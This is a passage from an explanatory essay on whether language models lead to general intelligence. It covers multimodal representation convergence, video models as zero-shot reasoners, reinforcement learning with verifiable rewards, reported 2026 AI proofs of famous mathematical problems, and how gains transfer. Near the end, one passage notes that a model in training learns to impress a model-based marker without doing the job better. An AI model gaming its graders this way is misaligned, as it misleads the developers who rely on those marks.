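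Alignment did not rise significantly with scores on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems. What text and image models share seems to be knowledge about the world rather than skill at reasoning. Even with good captions, alignment between text and image models was a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models trained on the same kind of data. The agreement also fits into about 100 dimensions, while the language models' vectors have between 1,536 and 5,120.

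Other researchers have narrowed the hypothesis. Wider and deeper networks can look more alike by some measures simply because of their size. When *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappears, but agreement about which things are close neighbours remains. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) finds that agreement about relations extends to larger structures, while agreement about exact distances is much weaker.

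Similar representations might still function differently in the two models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests this. The researchers took the vector that makes a text-only model more likely to produce a certain word, rotated it, and added it to one region of an image inside a vision-language model. The model then reported a different object in that region and nowhere else. They had fitted the rotation on other words, so it captured something general about how the two models relate. But a vision-language model usually contains a language model, so this result is less impressive than the same result would be with a model trained only on images.

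The strong form of the hypothesis, that the kind of data doesn't matter, goes well beyond the evidence. The weaker form helps explain why attaching an encoder works at all. A language model has already learned that cars are more like lorries than lemons, so a projector has to supply much less. The model may have learned far less about how a particular car looks from behind, which would explain why perception in Han's experiments depended so heavily on the encoder.

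### A video model given new problems

Vision models have also become more general without a language model to do their reasoning. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) that video models are developing the way language models did a few years earlier. They tested Veo 3, a model that generates short videos, on tasks it had not been trained to do. They gave it a first frame and an instruction, such as to slide a red circle along a maze's white path to a green circle, and checked whether the eight-second video showed a solution.

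The researchers analysed 18,384 videos covering 62 tasks judged by eye and seven scored numerically. Veo 3 could outline the objects in a photo, show which things would float, work out what would fit in a backpack and roll a burrito. Robert Geirhos, a member of the team, had earlier shown that image classifiers mistook a cat with elephant skin for an elephant. One of the Veo 3 tasks was to find the cat in such a picture.

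For the tasks judged by eye, the team made 12 attempts at each and treated any success as a sign that the model had the ability. This is a low bar. The numerical results are more informative:

- On mazes of five by five squares, Veo 3 solved 78% within ten attempts, and its predecessor Veo 2 solved 14%. Google had released the two models about half a year apart.
- When asked to line up the animals in a picture, it produced the right number in up to 93% of cases within ten attempts. Veo 2 did about as well as chance.
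- On tracing the edges in photos, it scored 0.77 at best, compared with 0.90 for a specialised program.

The 78% maze result counts a maze as solved if any of ten videos is right. If every maze were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the success rate p on a single attempt would satisfy 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.78, which gives a p of about 0.14, or one in seven. Mazes vary in difficulty, so the true average is higher, but 78% still overstates how reliable the model was. Its performance also depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. On a task of completing a symmetrical pattern, single-attempt success rates with the best and worst instructions differed by 40 to 64 percentage points.

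A language model rewrites each instruction before Veo 3 receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues accept that the language model probably solved some of the problems, including the Sudokus. To check the mazes, the symmetry task and a robot-navigation task, they gave the pictures to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong language model at the time, which could not reliably solve them. The video model therefore probably solved those tasks itself.

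However, Veo 3 takes its instructions in words and must have learned what they mean, so it isn't the counterexample Rothschild asked for, a capable video predictor trained without language. It does undermine the idea that vision can only be a narrow faculty.

A month later, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They wrote 59 problems in 12 categories, including geometry, physics, counting and medical images, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the videos from 0 to 4. The best model, OpenAI's Sora 2, averaged 1.72, and Veo 3 averaged 1.45. Veo 3 handled short, simple paths but almost always failed on long routes with many branches. When it folded flat shapes into solids, the faces sometimes passed through each other. When asked to manipulate a cucumber in a picture, it produced a new cucumber instead.

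The average combines five grades, including ones for how steady the picture is and how smooth the motion is, so it doesn't measure how many problems the models solved. Every model did best on steadiness or on keeping the relevant objects in view, and worst on following the instructions, where no model averaged above 0.59. Guo and colleagues conclude that video models can't yet reason reliably by themselves but might be useful alongside a reasoning model. The two studies are compatible, since one tested whether Veo 3 could ever solve a problem and the other measured how well it usually did. Both are more than a year old, and video models were improving quickly at the time.

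### Why text prediction produced reasoning first

Levine thinks the slower progress of video models needs explaining, because the idea of building intelligence by predicting video is older than the idea of doing it with text. He has offered two explanations.

In his interview with Patel, he imagined pointing a camera out of the window at clouds, water, cars and people. A system that has to predict everything in the scene could spend decades studying the ice particles in the clouds and never get to how the pedestrians behave. A person who writes about the scene leaves out nearly all of this detail, so a system that predicts text spends its effort on what people care about.

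This is close to Rothschild's point about the stolen bicycle and to LeCun's reason for not predicting pixels. Levine's remedy is to give the system a purpose. Someone who knows from the start that they will have to play tennis can watch a year of assorted sport for what is relevant to tennis, while someone who learns this only afterwards will have wasted most of the year.

The other explanation is more troubling for the route view. *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (Levine, 2025) suggests that LLMs may not learn about the world the way people do. People learned from experience how to represent the world, then wrote down the results. An LLM may acquire its abilities by copying these results, which Levine compares to an indirect way of "scanning human brains". Video models don't have this shortcut, so they would have to discover the kind of learning that let people form useful ideas in the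 first place.

If Levine is right, LLMs could be very good at using concepts that people already have and much worse at forming new ones from raw experience. Forming new concepts could plausibly be the part of intelligence that, on the component view, LLMs lack. Levine's account would also explain why Han's models gained so much more in reasoning than in perception, because people write down their arguments in far more detail than they describe what they see.

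Copying can still produce something new, however, and Levine gave Patel a good example. Dictionaries use the International Phonetic Alphabet to show how single words sound, and hardly anyone writes anything longer in it, but an LLM can write a whole recipe in it on request. The LLM has combined two things that people do separately. How far such combinations can go is an open question that Levine's argument doesn't settle.

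### Training on text and video together

Patel also passed on a DeepMind researcher's argument for why training a language model on images and video doesn't seem to make it much better with text. The researcher argued that text reaches the model as meaningful units while images reach it as little more than compressed pixels, so there is no common level at which one could help the other. Results from language models with attached image encoders can't show whether this is right, because the language model has done most of its learning before it receives an image.

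Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, a study from Meta and New York University with LeCun among its senior members, trained models on both from the start. A single network learned to predict the next token of text, and also to restore images and video frames that the researchers had mixed with random noise. It minimised a weighted sum of the two losses,

L = L_text + 3 L_image.

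In one comparison, Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data. Adding uncaptioned video did not worsen prediction of ordinary web text and may have slightly improved it. Adding captioned images worsened it slightly, which they attribute to the captions, which read differently from other text, rather than to the images. All the models trained on both text and visual data did slightly worse on a collection of notes that differed more from the training text than the web text did.

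Language helped vision more clearly. Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data improved the images the model generated. Training on varied data also worked better than specialising. Models trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of either text, captioned images or plain video beat a model trained on 100 billion tokens of such questions.

The most striking result was that the model learned to predict the effects of movement mostly from general training. The researchers gave it four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as text, trained it to generate the next view, and used its predictions to plan routes. When they varied the share of these navigation recordings in a 200-billion-token training budget, 1% was enough for competitive performance, and larger shares added almost nothing. The model could even follow free-form commands such as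 "get out of the shadow!", which were unlike the movements in its training data.

This supports an extended form of the route view, since one network trained by prediction learned both language and something like a world model. It also gives some support to LeCun, because uncaptioned video improved navigation more than any other addition. But the study doesn't show that video makes a model better at reasoning in general. It measured language mainly by how well the model predicted text, and hundreds of billions of tokens of video made hardly any difference on that measure.

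The default model also received its images through a frozen encoder, SigLIP 2, which had learned from captions. Some of the benefit of language to vision may therefore have come from the encoder's earlier training rather than the joint training. When the researchers fed in raw pixels instead, the model generated worse images but answered questions about images almost as well, so the encoder probably did not account for all of the benefit.

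The best amount of training data also grew faster for images than for text. For a training budget of C operations, it grew as C⁰·⁶³ for images and C⁰·⁵³ for text. At those rates, the best ratio of visual data to text would be about 51 times as high for a model with a trillion parameters as for one with a billion. A mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many small subnetworks, narrowed the gap. Without any instruction to divide the work, most of the subnetworks came to specialize in text and some in images, and those that handled both were more common in the later layers.

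Later work casts some doubt on how smoothly this scales. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) reports that text and vision interfere with each other during training, while audio hardly interferes with either. It also finds that repeating visual data soon stops helping. Its largest models also used a mixture of experts, so that design may not remove the conflict by itself. The studies used different data and different mixtures, so each study's findings may hold for its own setup.

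### Where multimodal models still fail

People can look at a picture and imagine what happens next. Zhou, Tao and colleagues tested models on this in *World Models Meet Language Models* (June 2026), using two sets of four-option questions on which guessing would score 25%. In one set, the model gets a picture of a maze or a box-pushing puzzle and must answer questions such as how many turns the solution takes. In the other, it gets a frame from a real video and must predict a physical outcome, such as which objects will touch first.

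| System | Puzzles | Real scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43.2% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model | 33.2% | 39.8% |
| The same model after training on worked examples | 61.8% | 59.6% |
| The same model after further training in using a video model | 72.3% | 70.4% |

The first two are general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google, and they did badly on problems that look easy. They are older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may well do better. The researchers also removed real-scene questions that were too easy for a small model, which lowers all the scores. Still, in mid-2026, models that could write complex software had trouble following a path through a picture.

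Language models that take images as input struggle with some visual problems partly because they have difficulty extracting the problem from the image. Wiedemer and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the video model Veo 3 on small mazes typed out in characters but struggled when given the mazes as images, even though both versions required the same planning. On larger, nine-by-nine mazes, Gemini fell behind Veo 3 even with the typed version, so solving a visual problem in pictures may have advantages.

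Zhou and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches. Their language model decides whether a question calls for a simulation, describes what to simulate, and receives a short clip from a separate video model. It then judges whether to believe the clip, and can ask for up to two more. Gemini 3 Flash often failed to use the video model when it had the choice, and forcing it to use a clip every time could make its answers worse, because many clips looked convincing but were wrong. The small model they trained asked for a clip on 42.5% of questions. Forcing it to ask every time lowered its puzzle score from 72.3% to 68.6%, and removing the clip check lowered it to 65.3%.

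The gains of about 10 points in the last row of the table come from learning to use the video model better, since the system in the row above could also call it. A proponent of the component view can fairly cite this as an example of a language model benefiting from a different kind of system. But the language model controls when to call the video model and whether to rely on its output. Most of the improvement on the puzzles, from 33.2% to 61.8%, also came in the earlier stage of training, on a few thousand worked examples. More training could therefore fix much of the small model's original failure, at least for puzzles of the kind it had practised.

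## What reasoning training adds to text prediction

Zhou's small model improved at puzzles mostly by imitating worked examples. Since 2024, developers have made larger gains using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model has to find the solutions itself. People who see language models as a route to general intelligence think this training teaches a text predictor to reason in general. Many critics think it only makes the model more reliable at things it could already do, and only in the few subjects where a computer can check the answers.

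### Why written steps help

A Transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, however hard the question is. A network with ten billion adjustable numbers performs about 20 billion operations per token, whether that token completes "The capital of France is" or begins the answer to 347 × 28. The computation also has a fixed depth. In a network with 40 layers, each layer can only build on the ones below it, so a calculation that needs hundreds of sequential steps may not fit within the computation for one token.

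Writing out the steps gets around this limit. Once the model has written "347 × 20 = 6,940", those tokens are part of its input, so another 40 layers can build on the result. The model can then write "347 × 8 = 2,776" and add the two to get 9,716. With T written tokens, the longest possible sequence of operations grows from 40 layers to about 40T layers.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much writing out intermediate steps adds to what a Transformer can compute. An idealised Transformer that has to answer at once can't keep track of the order of five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. If it can write a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in the length of the question, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary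 computer can solve in polynomial time. But the theorem only shows that suitable weights exist, and training still has to find them.

Pretraining alone produces some reasoning skills. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put eight worked examples before each question they gave PaLM, a pretrained model with 540 billion adjustable numbers. Its accuracy on school math word problems rose from 17.9% to 56.9% without further training.

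### Practising on one problem

Suppose developers use 347 × 28 as a training problem, though in practice they would choose something much harder. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then goes like this:

1. The model writes eight attempts. They differ because the choice of each token is partly random. Two attempts end in 9,716, and the other six contain slips such as a forgotten carry.
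2. A program compares each final answer with 9,716. It ignores the steps.
3. Each right attempt gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. In a common method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the software turns each reward rᵢ into an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Here m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so a right attempt gets +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58.
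4. Training adjusts the network to increase Σᵢ Aᵢ log p(attempt i), apart from some terms that keep each change small. The tokens in the two right attempts become more likely, and those in the other six less likely.

Developers repeat this over many thousands of problems. For a coding problem, the program in step 2 runs the model's code against a set of tests.

The quantity in step 4 looks much like the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, but the text now comes from the model itself, and the outcome determines whether training makes that text more or less likely. The method has two weaknesses. An attempt with two errors that cancel gets as much credit as a sound one. And if all eight attempts fail, nothing distinguishes them and the model learns nothing, so it needs problems it can already solve some of the time.

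In January 2025 DeepSeek reported using this method on a pretrained model without first showing it any worked solutions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its work. The developers had rewarded only right answers and a standard layout, so the model rechecked more because that led to more right answers.

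### Three famous problems in two weeks

In late 2026, AI systems solved three problems that mathematicians and computer scientists had worked on for decades. If reasoning training only made a model better at imitating what people have written, the model should fail on problems that nobody has solved.

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from zeros at the negative even numbers, ζ(s) is zero only where the real part of s is ½. This is equivalent to a strict limit on how irregular the prime numbers can be, in which the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √x log x.

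On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude and that also covers a family of related functions. He published it as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own check and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz (2026, *AI #196*).

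Alpöge contributed substantially to the proof. In the letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. From there, by his account, Claude far outpaced him. The proof adapts an argument that the mathematician Stepanov used on an easier analogue of the hypothesis. To make that argument work for whole numbers, Claude suggested applying an operation called a theta lift about √X times in a row to study a sum of X terms. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as the one that would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

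The second problem, the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, turned out to be false. Michael Freedman had shown in 1982 that any closed four-dimensional space with certain basic features of a sphere can be matched to the sphere continuously. The conjecture was that if the space is smooth, the match can be smooth too. On 4 December OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model constructs "exotic" spheres that have no smooth match. OpenAI is the only named author, as 新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026) points out. Lean accepted the proof that a counterexample exists, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

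The model found two routes to this result. One follows a programme that people had developed and relies on "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison defined with two other mathematicians. This route has not yet been checked in Lean, and Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, invites readers to use their own AIs to check it. The Lean proof takes the other route, which counts solutions, called monopoles, to equations from physics.

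The third problem, VP ≠ VNP, concerns the determinant and the permanent, two formulas that differ only in their signs for a table of any size. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can find the determinant of an n × n table in about n³ operations. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that computing the permanent takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications.

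An internal research version of Claude proved this on 23 November, and OpenAI released a different proof less than four hours later. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives Anthropic's bound as exp(Ω((log n)⁴ᐟ³)), so the number of operations grows at least as fast as exp(c(log n)⁴ᐟ³) for some positive constant c. Any polynomial nᵏ equals exp(k log n), and c(log n)⁴ᐟ³ eventually outgrows k log n however large k is, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. OpenAI's bound has the exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3.

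Of the three results, this one has the smallest recorded human contribution. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Claude found the proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. The 70-page paper has no human author, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026), though people had posed the problem and built the field around it.

Famous successes can mislead if nobody counts the failures. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems before its large release in October and published results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved. Only 21% were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases, so most of the results needed a general argument. Each result also took fairly little computing, about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use.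 By contrast, OpenAI used 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026).

In mathematics, these results refute the output-channel view, because nobody had already done the thinking and written it down for the models to repeat. The results are also a serious problem for any version of the component view in which reasoning is the missing part. They don't show how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning, pretraining or searching on a huge scale, and several of the objections are about this question.

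### Goals and consequences

Rich Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks LLMs are the wrong starting point. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said they learn to mimic people. A person who acts can compare the result with what they expected and learn from the difference. A text predictor has learned what somebody would say next, which Sutton distinguishes from predicting what will happen in the world. He also thinks intelligence consists of achieving goals, and he doesn't count next-token prediction as a goal because it changes nothing outside the system.

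This describes pretraining well but doesn't fit the model that tried 347 × 28 eight times, because that model acted and training changed it according to the result. Patel made a version of this argument to Sutton, citing models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because working out the consequences of given assumptions is like planning with a supplied model of the world. In ordinary life, he said, an agent has to learn that model from experience.

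Patel also argued that imitation and learning from experience complement each other, and the way rewards work supports his argument. A network with random settings would almost never write 9,716 by chance, so all eight of its attempts would fail and it would learn nothing. Imitating people gets the model to the point where some attempts succeed. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go without human games to imitate, but even random play in Go produces a winner, which gave it a reward to learn from, whereas random tokens almost never produce a proof.

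So Sutton's objection is now much weaker for tasks where a program can quickly supply the consequences of a model's actions. It still applies to running a school or treating a chronic illness, where the consequences take months to appear and no program can grade them. It also applies to deployed models whose weights no longer change.

### Whether practice adds ability or brings it out

A second objection is that a pretrained model can already solve the problems occasionally, and practice through reinforcement learning only makes it succeed more often. If so, practice can't take a model beyond what its training text contained.

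Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat the pretrained models they came from when each had one attempt, but with many attempts the pretrained models caught up and usually overtook them. The table shows which problems one such pair solved on two sets of competition mathematics.

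| Which model solved the problem | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 63.3% | 92.4% |
| Only the pretrained model | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| Only the model after reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Neither | 23.3% | 3.0% |

On the AIME, practice gave the model no problem that it couldn't solve before, and cost it four of the 30.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Chinese model, with random rewards. Its score on MATH500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so most of this model's gain must have come from behavior it had already learned. Random rewards did little for models from other families, so researchers who test only Qwen models may misjudge what the training does.

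The evidence on the other side comes from longer training and stricter marking. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Its single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 on the logic puzzles. The trained model also solved some puzzles that the original failed however many attempts it had, including one type that was not in the training set.

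Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected to how Yue's team had counted successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue's team had read some of the chains of thought and found sound reasoning behind most of the successes they checked on hard problems. But when Wen's team counted an attempt as a success only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained models stayed ahead at every number of attempts.

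In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues (2025) invented functions that rearrange strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so the model could not have seen them in pretraining. They first taught the model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, as in f(g(x)). The model learned a new skill, combining functions it already knew, and became better at combining three or more. Training it on its own correct solutions to the same problems, without the rest of the reinforcement-learning method, did not have this effect.

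The two camps are partly arguing about the word "ability". A network gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts even an untrained one would eventually write out the proof of VP ≠ VNP, but nobody would conclude that it had the ability all along. The model has to succeed within a practical number of attempts, and for long problems that depends heavily on how reliable each step is. If a proof needs 100 correct steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99%, it will succeed more than once in three. A critic could say that the change from 90% to 99% brings out an ability that was already there, but that change can determine whether the model finds the proof in practice.

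The experiments by Yue's team are still good evidence that short training on small models mostly makes the models more consistent. They are weaker evidence about the leading systems, which have had far more training and can search for days.

### Altered and longer puzzles

Two studies from Apple did much to popularise the idea that models match patterns instead of reasoning. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant details to school word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis. The weakest model's accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points on these problems. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason, fell by 17.5 points, still a far larger drop than an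 attentive adult would show.

The second study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models on increasingly long puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten. The models did well with few discs, but their accuracy fell to zero as discs were added. As they neared that point, they wrote shorter chains of thought, even though they had room for more, and giving them the full procedure hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a tower that took 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that took 11. The researchers suggested that the model had seen few examples of the river puzzle during training.

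Some of these failures came from flaws in the test. As Alex Lawsen pointed out, the river puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three have no solution, yet models scored zero for not finding one. Slips also accumulate, so a model that gets 99% of moves right would complete 1,023 moves about once in 29,000 tries, even if it understood the procedure perfectly. These problems do not explain why the models gave up early, or why one model failed an 11-move puzzle when it could manage 31 moves in another. Those results seem to reflect real gaps in what the models of early 2025 had learned.

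Later systems have got past the length limit. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and gave each call the procedure and one move to make. Several calls voted on every move. This supports the explanation that errors build up, though it also shows how much the result depended on the surrounding software. Astra's near-perfect score on unfamiliar games is better evidence about new kinds of puzzle, since nobody gave Astra a procedure. A proof that Lean accepts can't contain a false step, so the recent results required the systems to produce very long arguments and to find and repair their own mistakes.

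This doesn't rule out new examples like the kiwi one. But the prediction that LLMs would reach their limit on longer puzzles soon proved wrong.

### Creative leaps

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind raises a more demanding objection in *LLMs Can't Jump* (2026). He starts from Einstein's account of how science works, in which a scientist goes from experience to axioms, deduces their consequences and compares these with experience. The deductions follow rules, but no rule leads from experience to the axioms, so the scientist has to jump. Einstein did this when he realised that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight, which led him to treat gravity and acceleration as equivalent and eventually to general relativity. Zahavy grants that LLMs are good at finding patterns in data and are getting better at deduction, but thinks they have no mechanism for the jump. He thinks Einstein's jump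 depended on imagining a physical experience.

The recent proofs contain some remarkable inventions. One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards such a proof for most of her career. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes her in *Shtetl-Optimized* describing the proof's central device as a "completely new bizarre code" and "alien craziness", unlike either of the standard constructions.

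In November OpenAI also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n²·²⁵. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected it to be much easier to prove any exponent above 2 than to prove P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Many of his colleagues had been confident that the exponent was 2.

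These inventions are hard to explain as recombinations of familiar tricks, and they count against the claim that LLMs can't be creative. Zahavy can still reply that they differ from Einstein's leap. In each case people had written down the question and the axioms, and the system had to connect them, whereas nobody had told Einstein to rethink gravity. This reply is close to Levine's suspicion that LLMs are better at using human concepts than at forming new ones from experience. The Poincaré proof that uses lasagna modules fits that suspicion well, but the strange new code fits it less well because people had never thought of it.

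Demis Hassabis has suggested testing whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 would arrive at general relativity. The result would bear directly on Zahavy's argument. Until somebody runs such a test, Zahavy's narrower claim is a reasonable conjecture that the mathematical results neither confirm nor refute.

### How far the gains spread

The most important question for the dispute about general intelligence is whether practice on mathematics and code makes a model better at anything else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, considers the possibility that AI will solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

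Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 open models trained to reason. Most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. The team then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone in two ways. Imitating worked solutions often made it worse at other tasks, while practising with rewards improved its other kinds of reasoning and preserved its general abilities. The poor transfer in many models may therefore have come from imitation rather than from training on mathematics. Sutton could welcome this result, since learning from consequences worked better than copying. It also helps the view that LLMs are a route to general intelligence, because the learner was an LLM.

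The gains don't spread evenly across subjects, however. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 problems in six areas and tested how practice in one affected the others. The model got better at mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining text, when it practised in other areas. It improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when it practised on them directly. This fits the idea that practice in one subject can bring out what the model learned about another during pretraining, and that it brings out less when the model learned little.

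A program can check answers in all of these areas, but often can't in everyday inference. "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" doesn't strictly rule out getting the money anyway, but people assume you get it only if you mow. They take "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" to mean that the pizza is there whether or not you're hungry. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) gave such sentences to 25 LLMs and 313 people in four languages. People drew both inferences. Some models followed strict logic and ignored what the speaker obviously meant, while others applied one interpretation to every sentence. Models trained to reason did no better than the rest.

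That is a useful warning that a model can be good at proofs and still lack common sense about conversation, but the comparison between the two groups of models is rough. Morosi and colleagues class GPT-4o mini as a reasoning model, which it isn't, and put some models that can reason at length in the other group. They also scored answers by whether they matched the usual human reading, so they would mark a model wrong for replying that nobody can tell whether Paul got his money, even though that reply is logically correct. The newest models in the study date from 2025.

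Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One of the October proofs, of the Unique Games Conjecture, is a small example. Lean accepted the proof, but Moshkovitz called the paper so badly written that it was impossible to read without help from an AI. It was full of irrelevant citations, and related claims were scattered across it. The same system had produced the argument and the explanation, but a program could check only the argument, leaving readers to judge the explanation. Claude had a similar problem with the Riemann hypothesis. Its account in English ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided to release only the code. Mowshowitz calls AIs "remarkably bad" at writing in general.

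Open-ended abilities may still be improving even as the gap grows, only more slowly than mathematics, which has improved extremely fast. Developers can generate millions of checked attempts at a proof but not at a good wedding plan, and this difference, rather than the design of LLMs, may explain the gap. If this is the whole explanation, better ways of marking open-ended work should narrow the gap.

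Developers are already trying this, for example by writing a list of criteria for each task, such as whether a medical answer mentions a dangerous side effect, and having a second model award marks for each. But a model in training learns whatever earns marks, including ways to impress the marker without doing the job better. This is a greater risk with a language model marking essays than with Lean, which is almost impossible to fool. People who think language models are only one component of intelligence would expect progress on open-ended work to stall however good the marking becomes, because they think judgment about people and situations needs a different kind of system. People who see language models as a route to general intelligence would expect progress to continue as the marking improves. Nobody has yet produced marking for open-ended work that is good enough to show which view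 is right.

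## How to tell whether an ability is general

When a model gets better at mathematics, law and coding in the same year, one general ability may have improved, or its developers may have worked on three separate skills. Because the scores look the same either way, researchers try to tell the difference with other tests. They check whether scores on different tasks correlate, give models tasks unlike any they have practised, and measure how much of people's work the models can do, although a narrow system can pass any one of these tests.

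### Scores that rise and fall together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many later studies have confirmed this. The average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and a single general factor, called g, accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences in people's scores. Psychologists still disagree about what g is. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the well-established statistical pattern from the claim that one mental capacity causes it. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the pattern would also appear if each test drew on a different selection of many small abilities, because the selections would overlap.

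One way to find such a factor is to compute the first principal component. Take these invented scores for five models:

| Model | Training budget | Mathematics | Coding | History | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | 30 | 40 | 50 | −1.1 |
| B | $1 million | 40 | 50 | 30 | −1.1 |
| C | $1 million | 50 | 30 | 40 | −1.1 |
| D | $10 million | 60 | 60 | 60 | +1.1 |
| E | $100 million | 70 | 70 | 70 | +2.2 |

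First, put the tests on the same scale by subtracting each test's mean (50) and dividing by its standard deviation (15.8). Call the results z₁, z₂ and z₃. Then find the weights that make the sum

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃, with w₁² + w₂² + w₃² = 1,

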